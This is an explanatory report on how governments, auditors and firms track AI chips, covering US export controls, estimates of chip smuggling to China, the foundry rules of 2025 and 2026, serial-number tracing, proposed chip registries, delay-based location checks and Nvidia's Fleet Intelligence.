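# How governments, auditors and developers learn where AI chips are and how they are used

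## Who sees what between the chip factory and the running model

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. A handful of companies design the advanced ones, with the American firm Nvidia far ahead, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The chips then pass through assemblers, resellers, data centres and cloud companies in many countries. Each company keeps records of its own part of the supply chain, and nobody has all the records.

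Visibility is reliable knowledge of how many AI chips exist, where they are, who uses them and for what. Governments want it for two main reasons. First, US law keeps the most powerful chips from China and several other countries, so officials need to notice diversion, which happens when a controlled chip is sold lawfully and then moved to a place or user the law forbids. Second, many proposals for checking what AI developers do, including agreements between rival states, start with the chips because they are physical, countable and hard to do without.

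### The path of one server

One example is a server that holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design that researchers still use as a unit of computing power. Nvidia designs the chips but owns no factory. It knows how many it ordered and received, and which companies bought them. TSMC is the foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. It counts the wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints the chips, and the number of working chips on each wafer. It knows that Nvidia is the customer and has no business reason to know more.

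A packaging plant then joins each working chip to its memory and logs what came in, what passed and where it sent the parts. TSMC does most of this packaging for Nvidia as well. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that a chip can go through several rounds of testing and more than one trip before it reaches a customer. Chips can therefore cross borders for legitimate reasons. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, followed shipments from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has testing plants, and found that some of the supposedly tested chips went on to Hong Kong.

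The server assembler, usually Dell, Supermicro or one of several Taiwanese firms, is the first to handle the finished machine. It mounts the chips, gives the server a serial number and records the buyer and delivery address. If the buyer will run the server itself, that record is a very good guide to who has the chips and where they are. But the buyer is often a distributor, which has an invoice for the next sale and a commercial reason not to tell the assembler who its customer is.

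By this point Nvidia no longer knows where most machines are. According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators in December 2026 that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls but has very little visibility once they sell the systems on. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that smuggled machines came "from our customers' customers' customer". This account is convenient for a seller, but it also matches how the trade works.

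A data centre's operator closely tracks each server's power use (about ten kilowatts), its place in a rack and the heat it gives off. The operator may not own the servers, though, since many operators rent out space and electricity to tenants who supply their own equipment. The tenant may be a cloud provider, which rents out computing power by the hour. Cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. A cloud provider knows which account used how many chips, for how long, and who paid. It does not ordinarily look at what the customer computes, and the account holder may be a shell company or a reseller.

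The model developer knows which model the computation is for, which data it uses and how many weeks it takes. The developer often doesn't know which physical chips did the work, because it bought capacity in a region rather than specific machines. Last in the chain are the people and companies that send requests to the finished model. The developer can log each request, but it learns the purpose only as far as the text reveals it. Export law uses the term "end user" only for the organisation that finally uses a chip or the computing power it provides, which in this example is the developer.

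### Four questions and who can answer them

*How many chips exist?* Companies at the top of the supply chain can answer this best, because there are few of them and almost every chip appears in their records. Outsiders can come fairly close without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an open sales database that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the inputs to AI, builds from financial reports and company disclosures. The errors in such a count are still large in absolute terms. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that its companion tally of chip owners had in effect counted Oracle's chips twice, and it subtracted computing power equal to about 1 million H100s, around 5 percent of the total. The correction was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

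Counting also requires a unit, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. US export law uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. This figure excludes the speed-up a chip can get by skipping zeros, and it counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The formula includes bit length because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. The H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same at either length. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Since October 2023, the main threshold for US export controls has been a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Researchers mostly prefer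 to measure performance in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100 counts as 1. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over 2 H100e.

Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that Singapore accounted for nearly 18 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2025, although few end users are there. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* quotes Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying that the chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, "did not even enter Singapore". An invoice address shows who the buyer is on paper. To learn where the chip is, someone has to inspect it in person or the chip has to report its own location, ideally by attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its own identity or state.

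Inspecting a rack of chips doesn't show who is using them, because the user may be logged in from another continent. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The difference between owning and using chips also affects national totals. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes smuggled chips and rented access. It estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100e (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million. The rented amount is the least certain part of that estimate. Only cloud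 providers could supply the figure, and if they track it, they do not publish it. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they apparently do not give it to the US government either.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that a checker could establish, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has and how it splits that power between training and running models. Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the cables between chips might report this remotely, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. A month of full load looks much the same whether the model being trained is meant for customer service or for finding security flaws in other people's software. The developer and its employees know the purpose, and an outside auditor can find out if the developer lets one in.

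### When to believe a source

A source is more credible when it has access to what it describes, is independent of the party under scrutiny, and makes claims that others can check by another means. Few sources do well on all three. The UN board's brief says that several governments already require developers to report on their own systems, but that these reports do not replace outside verification.

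Nvidia's staff visited customers' data centres, and Huang said that the company had repeatedly tested and sampled sites around the world "and found no diversion". In May 2025 he told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that by December 2026 he no longer repeated this when members of Congress pressed him, and he told the Senate that smuggling had happened. None of this proves that he lied in 2025. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition, told CBS News that a determined customer could have evaded Nvidia even if it had tracked its chips diligently. But a company that earns money on each sale has little reason to look for wrongdoing by its buyers, and its statements should be read with that in mind. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen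 Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting". This describes only what the company believed, so it could be true even if customers did divert chips.

Lava, an Israeli security firm independent of Nvidia and the Chinese operator, identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips inside the network of the state-owned China Telecom. US rules bar these chips from China. Lava found them through a monitoring program that data centre operators sometimes leave reachable from outside without a password. It could not establish where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia played down the finding but did not deny it.

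A case in Shanghai shows what a second route can add. A company there, Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, pledged its servers as collateral for financing and had to list them in filings to the Chinese government. Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* says Bloomberg's reporters found the filings. The listed machines included 22 Dell servers with H800s, a variant of the H100 that US rules have barred from China since 2023. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that the serial numbers matched when the reporters checked them with a person who knew about Dell's sale of those servers to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company. Because the borrower's filings and the seller's transaction records were created independently, the match is good evidence that the servers changed hands,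 though it shows little about how that happened or who arranged it. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

Customs statistics allow a cruder comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

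### The US controls

Most of the experience with these sources comes from the US attempt to keep advanced chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted advanced chips in general in October 2022, after narrower limits on Nvidia's products that August, and tightened the rules in October 2023. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had built to fit under the earlier limits. BIS relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. Washington approved sales of the much stronger H200 in January 2026 under certain conditions, according to The Standard's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. In the autumn of 2026 the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell family, including the B200 and B300, remained barred,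 while officials decided case by case on the H20, the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. They have approved about 880,000 of these less advanced chips for Chinese buyers. The rules covered where a chip went but not who used it remotely, as Mediafax's *Cum folosesc firmele chineze cipurile Nvidia fără să le cumpere* points out, until BIS extended them to remote access in November 2026.

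### Estimates of diversion

In October 2026 Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* relayed a Bloomberg report that US officials believed China had already smuggled more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. The same figure had appeared in July 2025, when Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to count the chips that builders planned to install in about 30 data centres in China's western deserts. Bloomberg found no evidence at the time that anybody had obtained those chips, as The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reported. The officials may have intelligence that at least that many have since been smuggled, but they have not published any.

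The fullest public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with 90 percent confidence that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 466,000 when counted in chips of all types. The researchers used two methods to estimate the total.

On the export side, Epoch AI's researchers listed every case in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, both allegations, make up nearly nine tenths of that total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. In the second, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia's own staff could account for about 86,000. The missing chips are not necessarily in China, and Epoch AI's model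 allows for the possibility that none are. The researchers discounted the cases for such doubts, then scaled them up to include undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, a rate they based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so each chip remaining after the discount counts as four. It would count as ten at a 10 percent detection rate and as 1.25 at 80 percent. Epoch AI says the evidence cannot settle which rate is right, and its text gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another.

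The estimate from the Chinese side multiplied the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It gave a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the estimate from the export side. The two estimates overlap, but each has a range spanning roughly a factor of ten, so they would probably have overlapped anyway.

Earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year, and complained that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 at around 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and warned that this came from a model, not a count of confirmed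 cases. Epoch AI used parts of that model in its vendor calculation, so its estimate does not independently confirm CNAS's 2024 figure.

Courts and public records have established far smaller amounts. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case in which a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Epoch AI's list attributes 1,776 chips to Hao Global. C4ADS traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, to Chinese universities and research institutes over about half a year, and $13.4 million of chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025.

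An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips account for about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. These figures do not strictly contradict each other, because Nvidia's covers only diversion that prosecutors have brought to court, while most of Epoch AI's is a guess at the diversion they have missed. Both figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

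## Sales records, serial numbers and location reports from chip and server makers

Chip and server makers' records become outdated once a machine ships, because the buyer seldom has to tell them about a resale. US officials have responded mainly by requiring foundries to find out more before a chip leaves the factory. More recently, Nvidia has started collecting location reports from some chips that are already running.

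### TSMC silicon in a Huawei chip

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses electronics, took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI chip that Huawei sells in China as an alternative to Nvidia's. Engineers can strip a chip layer by layer and compare its dimensions and markings with those of chips made by known manufacturing processes. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020, and TSMC said it had supplied Huawei with nothing since September of that year. Reuters reported on 22 October 2024 that TechInsights had shared the finding with TSMC, which then notified the US Commerce Department.

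A few days later Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The public evidence about which factory made the dies is fairly good, but there is much less about how they got from Sophgo's order into Huawei's chip and who knew.

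The quantities are also estimates. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told the centre of more than 2 million dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the figure at nearly 3 million in a Reuters report the following month, which also said that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A 910B does roughly a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so 2 million dies would equal about 650,000 H100e if they all ended up in working chips. That is about the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, so one foundry customer may have obtained as much computing power as the whole black market in finished chips supplied.

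TSMC had the order, the design data and the wafers, but apparently didn't know whom it was working for. In the preamble to a rule on foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave several reasons why this can happen, though it didn't name TSMC. A contract may forbid the foundry to examine the customer's design file. Even if the foundry can examine the file, its engineers may struggle to work out how fast the finished chip will be. The foundry may also send the dies to a packaging firm chosen by the customer, and that firm can combine several less powerful dies into one powerful chip.

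BIS's earlier guidance had not helped much. Since October 2023, it had told foundries to treat a chip as a red flag, a sign of possible diversion that a seller must resolve before going ahead, if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor in most AI chips). An H100 has 80 billion transistors. But BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed the legal performance threshold. A designer could therefore exceed the threshold without raising a red flag by keeping the transistor count just below 50 billion.

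### The January 2025 rule, step by step

The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries had to comply from the end of that month. Foundries could previously rely largely on the customer's statement that a chip fell below the threshold, but BIS now presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip until somebody credible shows otherwise.

When a young company asks a foundry to make a processor, the foundry first checks its own manufacturing process. The presumption applies if the foundry will make a logic chip, meaning one that computes rather than stores, with a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. It also applies if the chip's transistors are non-planar, a shape the industry adopted at about that generation. BIS chose this test because the foundry can apply it without information from the customer. While the presumption stands, the foundry needs a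 licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world.

Whether the presumption applies also depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers vetted by a committee of US agencies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Tesla. The presumption does not apply to these companies, and the foundry can rely on what they say about a chip's performance. Other designers can apply to join the list. The committee considers their ownership, their record on export controls and their ability to prevent diversion, and it may want to visit them before deciding. Companies are ineligible if they or their ultimate parent are based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

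Our young company isn't on the list, but it may count as an *authorised* designer. It must be based in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate closely with the United States on export controls, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or an embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This status was meant to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers could hold it without applying until 13 April 2026. After that, they would have to apply for approval and would remain authorised for only 180 days while BIS considered the application. Six days before the deadline, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to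 process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers and require 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry can still overcome the presumption with a transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging firm makes the same statement. (Attestation here means a statement signed by a company, not the cryptographic kind that a device produces.) BIS listed 24 approved packaging firms, including TSMC, the American company Amkor and Taiwan's ASE. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

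Nobody actually counts transistors. The rule defines an approximate figure for each die:

approximate transistor count = transistors that fit in one square millimetre with this process × die area in square millimetres

The packager then adds up the transistors on all the dies in the package. A process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre puts 27 billion on a 300-square-millimetre die, which is below the limit. If the designer has two of these dies joined in one package, the total is 54 billion and the presumption stands. A foundry that only makes the dies would count 27 billion on each die in both cases, so the rule relies on whoever does the packaging.

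Every quarter, a foundry must report to BIS the controlled chips it has sold for authorised designers. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, the products and model numbers, and the quantity. It also includes a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a company that may not be real, a party to the transaction who is on a US blacklist, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, or a payment that seems too high. An unresolved "yes" to one of the questions is a red flag, and the foundry must investigate before it proceeds. BIS made foundries do the reporting because very few of them can produce such chips, while there are many designers and packagers. Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry no longer has to report on it.

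The foundries' reports gave BIS regular information about customers it knew little about. They list quantities but not serial numbers, and they don't cover the designer's own sales. If an approved designer sells its chips to a distributor who diverts them, the foundry has still complied with the rule.

### What November 2026 changed for foundries

The transistor count also left a gap, because it shows that a chip is small but not who is behind its designer. The South Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the scheme that officials had in mind. Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each piece stays below the limit, and have the pieces made in South Korea or Taiwan. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging route. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including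 Samsung, so the change worried South Korea's industry.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that mostly concerns rented computing power and exports to particular countries, but also has a part on foundries. It took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule abolishes both the foundry's and the packager's transistor-count attestations for designers located in an arms-embargoed country, in one of two broader groups of countries that raise security concerns, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies to designers whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. The National Law Review (2026) advises foundries to screen their customers again for both the designer's location and its parent's, since a designer with an office in an unlisted country may have a parent in a listed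 one.

The foundry must now obtain a licence unless these designers are approved or authorised. A front company with a Chinese parent cannot be approved or authorised, however small its chip. A designer that is truly Singaporean can apply for approval but must wait for a decision.

Second, for chips that actually exceed the performance threshold, a foundry or packager now needs a licence to ship to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this immediately affects Israeli designers, because Israel is outside the countries whose companies can be authorised. Those that had not already been approved therefore faced disruption, although nobody had accused them of wrongdoing.

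The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the use of those factories as one of three routes to computing power that the rule tries to close, along with renting chips abroad and diverting finished ones. The change probably makes the Sophgo pattern harder to repeat, but it relies heavily on BIS's ability to vet companies. Unless the agency postpones the date again, authorised status will become temporary at the end of 2026, lasting 180 days while a designer awaits approval. Approval will then be the only lasting option for designers that can't use the transistor count. The rule also depends on someone identifying the designer's ultimate parent.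 The foundry asks the designer for this information, and a designer set up to hide its owner will have a false answer prepared.

### Tracing a server by its serial number

Serial numbers help trace a server that has turned up somewhere it should not be. The chassis has a serial number, and the chips inside carry electronic identifiers that software can read. Anyone who learns one of these numbers can ask the manufacturer which customer received the machine.

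On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a system containing 72 of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Its reporters identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, built the system. A system of this size usually fills a rack. By the estimates in *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review's article on the new rule, 72 B200s would have a combined TPP of about 2.6 million, equal to that of about 164 H100s. With B300s the figure would be 3.9 million, or about 246 H100s.

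Gigabyte checked the serial numbers against its own records. Three days after Bloomberg's report, its spokesman, Vincent Liu, told a press conference that they matched shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. He said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that Gigabyte did not know how it had got there. The company did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over missing chips, was one of its customers.

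This is stronger evidence than the match between Shanghai Longteng's loan filings and Dell's sales, for which the reporters relied on a person who knew about the sales. Here the manufacturer publicly confirmed the link and suffered for it, with its shares falling by nearly 6 percent that morning. A company has little reason to invent a connection between its servers and a smuggling scandal.

From the trace, Gigabyte learned who the last buyer in its records was, but not what happened to the rack over the following year. The Malaysian customer may have sent it to China, or sold it in good faith to another company, and that company or a later one may have moved it. The rack may also have been stolen. A serial number in a document doesn't strictly prove that the hardware is at the listed location, either. Companies linked to the same data centre had used up to $270 million of computing equipment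 to raise money, according to Chinese central bank records that Reuters examined. A borrower has an incentive to list machines it doesn't have. To settle these questions, investigators would need the customer's sales contracts, the freight records and a physical inspection of the rack.

Gigabyte required customers to promise in writing that they would not divert its servers, and it told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It said it would immediately stop supplying the Malaysian customer if it found a breach, and that it believed it had made further small shipments to that customer after the rack. Gigabyte evidently saw no sign of a problem in its records, since a written promise doesn't show whether the customer is keeping it. The company added that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it.

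Smugglers can also hinder tracing simply by changing labels. In a case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025 alongside that of Hao Global, the Houston company that pleaded guilty to smuggling, prosecutors alleged that people at US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company called Sandkyan. New labels don't change the identifiers inside the chips, but an inspector has to switch the machine on to read those. In both Shanghai cases, the numbers became known only because somebody in China had written them in a document that reporters obtained. Smugglers who learn of that reporting will presumably be more careful about what they write down.

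### Proposals for a chip registry

Gigabyte could name one buyer because it had recorded that sale, but a chip registry would also record every later sale. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a scheme for monitoring large AI training runs. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity, and its owner would have to report any change of ownership. Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggested the same year that a registry could work alongside inspections of randomly chosen chips.

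The manufacturer would enter each chip or server in a registry when it leaves the factory, with its serial number and first buyer. On resale, the seller would report the buyer and the new address, and would remain responsible until the buyer confirms. Owners would also report machines they scrap or lose.

In the Gigabyte case, a registry's main effect would have been to make quiet resale riskier, since a customer would know that officials had its name listed with a serial number and that it would have to produce the machine or explain its absence. A registry would not have revealed how the rack travelled, and it would hardly have sped up the trace, which took Gigabyte only three days. A registry also gives inspectors a complete list to sample from. If 5 percent of an owner's chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at random from the list, the chance that all 60 are present is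 0.95 to the power of 60, or less than 5 percent.

BIS estimates that an ordinary electronic export filing takes three minutes. If the world had 20 million AI chips in servers of eight, filing one transfer report for each of the 2.5 million servers would take 125,000 hours, or about a year's work for 60 people. That is a small expense for an industry whose racks cost millions of dollars each. The larger expenses are likely to be correcting wrong entries, recording repairs that swap one chip for another, chasing owners who do not answer, and carrying out inspections to deter false reports.

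The most obvious objection to a registry is that smugglers will lie. A front company can register a rack at a real address in Malaysia, ship it to China, and keep confirming every year that it is still in Malaysia. Without inspections or location reports, the registry would list this false entry alongside the honest ones, which would make it look somewhat more credible. Defenders can answer that the entry at least provides a company name and a specific claim that somebody can check, which is more than exists now. I find this persuasive only where the checks are done.

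Another objection is that a US agency can threaten to cut off a foreign reseller but can't easily make it keep good records. A company that expects to exist for only six months may not care about the threat. Owners of the millions of chips already in use would also have to register them retroactively. The finished database would show how much computing power every AI company owns and where, information that rivals and foreign intelligence services would want. An agency could limit this risk by holding the records itself and letting others ask only whether a given serial number is where a seller claims it is.

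The November 2026 rule requires monthly reports for some exports to five countries. These reports are a step in this direction, but they record product types and quantities, not serial numbers.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A registry contains what owners declare. If a chip could prove its location, that declaration could be checked without a visit. Satellite navigation is poorly suited to this because its signals barely penetrate a data centre and are fairly easy to fake. A more promising method measures how long a message takes to travel between the chip and a server at a known location.

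A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it and sends the result back. The landmark measures how long the reply took and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds the message covers at most 200*t* kilometres in total, and half of that is the way out:

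greatest possible distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply 8 milliseconds after contacting a chip, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, or in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because replies from those cities would take at least 26 and 38 milliseconds respectively.

A chip known to be within 800 kilometres of Singapore may still be in any of several countries, since that circle includes all of peninsular Malaysia and large parts of Sumatra and Borneo. A second landmark narrows this down. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres from there, so it cannot be in Singapore, which is about 300 kilometres away. The coarser estimate is often good enough for keeping chips out of China.

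A fast answer proves that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A 40-millisecond answer would be expected from Shanghai, but a chip in Johor with a bad connection could produce it too. These delays may cause a false alarm about an honest owner, but they don't make a distant chip look close. Checkers have to be careful when they correct for them, however. If they subtract 3 milliseconds for the time that signing usually takes, and a smuggler finds a way to sign in 1, the chip can seem 200 kilometres closer than it is.

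Radio links through the air and some new kinds of fibre carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, which is faster than the formula assumes. A cautious checker would therefore use 150*t*, which gives a limit of 1,200 kilometres for the Singapore example and still excludes every city on the Chinese mainland.

A smuggler can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore by relaying the messages through a computer in Singapore, because the messages still have to travel to Shanghai and back. The smuggler would need to have the chip's secret key in Singapore, which means extracting it from the hardware. Manufacturers try hard to prevent this, and the smuggler would have to repeat it for every chip. Disconnecting the chip is far easier. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, or it may be broken, in storage, or in a network that its owner keeps off the internet for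 good security reasons. The value of delay measurement therefore depends at least as much on a rule for unresponsive chips as on the physics. The rule could, for example, require the owner to reconnect the chip within some weeks or show it to an inspector.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia uses some of these ideas in Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 primarily as a tool for running data centres. The customer installs software that monitors the chips' health, checks their integrity and keeps an inventory. The software can also estimate where the chips are, using data they supply and network delays. Nvidia said at the time that the software could only read data and gave the company no way to switch chips off. This matters in China, where officials suspect that American chips have hidden functions.

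Installation was voluntary at first. In November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the requirements, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Other companies could still decline. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which gives Nvidia leverage over companies that want the status. Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners must enrol to keep their status, or whether the requirement would extend to other regions.

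The software shows customers their own chips. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it, and Tom's Hardware mentions no arrangement for passing the data to BIS. It also doesn't give the number of chips enrolled. Without that number, it is hard to say how much the system adds, because location reports are most useful when someone can compare them with sales. If Nvidia sold a cloud company 10,000 chips and only 7,000 report from its data centres, the other 3,000 need an explanation. But if the company can choose which machines to enrol, the reports show only that those 7,000 chips are in its data centres.

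The requirement also doesn't reach shell companies that buy servers through a distributor, because they never apply for partner status. Companies that want a long relationship with Nvidia will install the software, but they already have the most to lose from diversion. The requirement may still do some good, since it covers the region that many diverted chips have passed through, according to US authorities. If an enrolled chip disappears, there will also be a record of the date and its last known location, which Gigabyte did not have for its rack.

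### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House that month. As introduced, the Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location before export. Sellers would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering.

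The duty to report may matter as much as the technology. It would have required Gigabyte to take its findings to BIS even if no official had asked. It would also give Nvidia a reason to think carefully about which location data it receives, since a company that collects none has nothing to report. A law that lets sellers decide what data to collect could reward them for collecting less, so the duty to report belongs with a requirement to build in location checks.

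The bill does not prescribe a method, and its 180-day deadline leaves little time to design new hardware. The quickest way to comply would be to measure delays using the keys and software already in recent chips. The system would largely exclude older chips and those already abroad.

No duty for chips to report their location was in force in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware described Fleet Intelligence as voluntary for everyone except prospective partners in Southeast Asia. Two weeks later, BIS issued a rule that added licences, customer checks and reports, but the National Law Review's summary lists no requirement for chips to report their location.

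## On-site checks of declared buyers

While chips are not required to report their location, the most direct way to learn whether a buyer still has them is to visit. US officials do this through end-use checks, which confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. Nvidia and the server makers also send their own staff to customers. In the two largest suspected diversion cases, both US officials and company staff visited the buyer at a time when investigators suspect many of the chips were already elsewhere.

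### How BIS carries out a check

The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure for end-use checks in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The audit dealt with exports that might reach Russia or Belarus, but the bureau uses these checks for all the goods it controls, including AI chips.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has received 200 AI servers. A compliance specialist at BIS, who searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky exports, notices that the company is new and the order is large, and gets approval for a check. Because the servers have already arrived, this will be a *post-shipment verification*. BIS can also make a *pre-licence check*, before the goods leave, to find out whether a buyer is what it claims to be.

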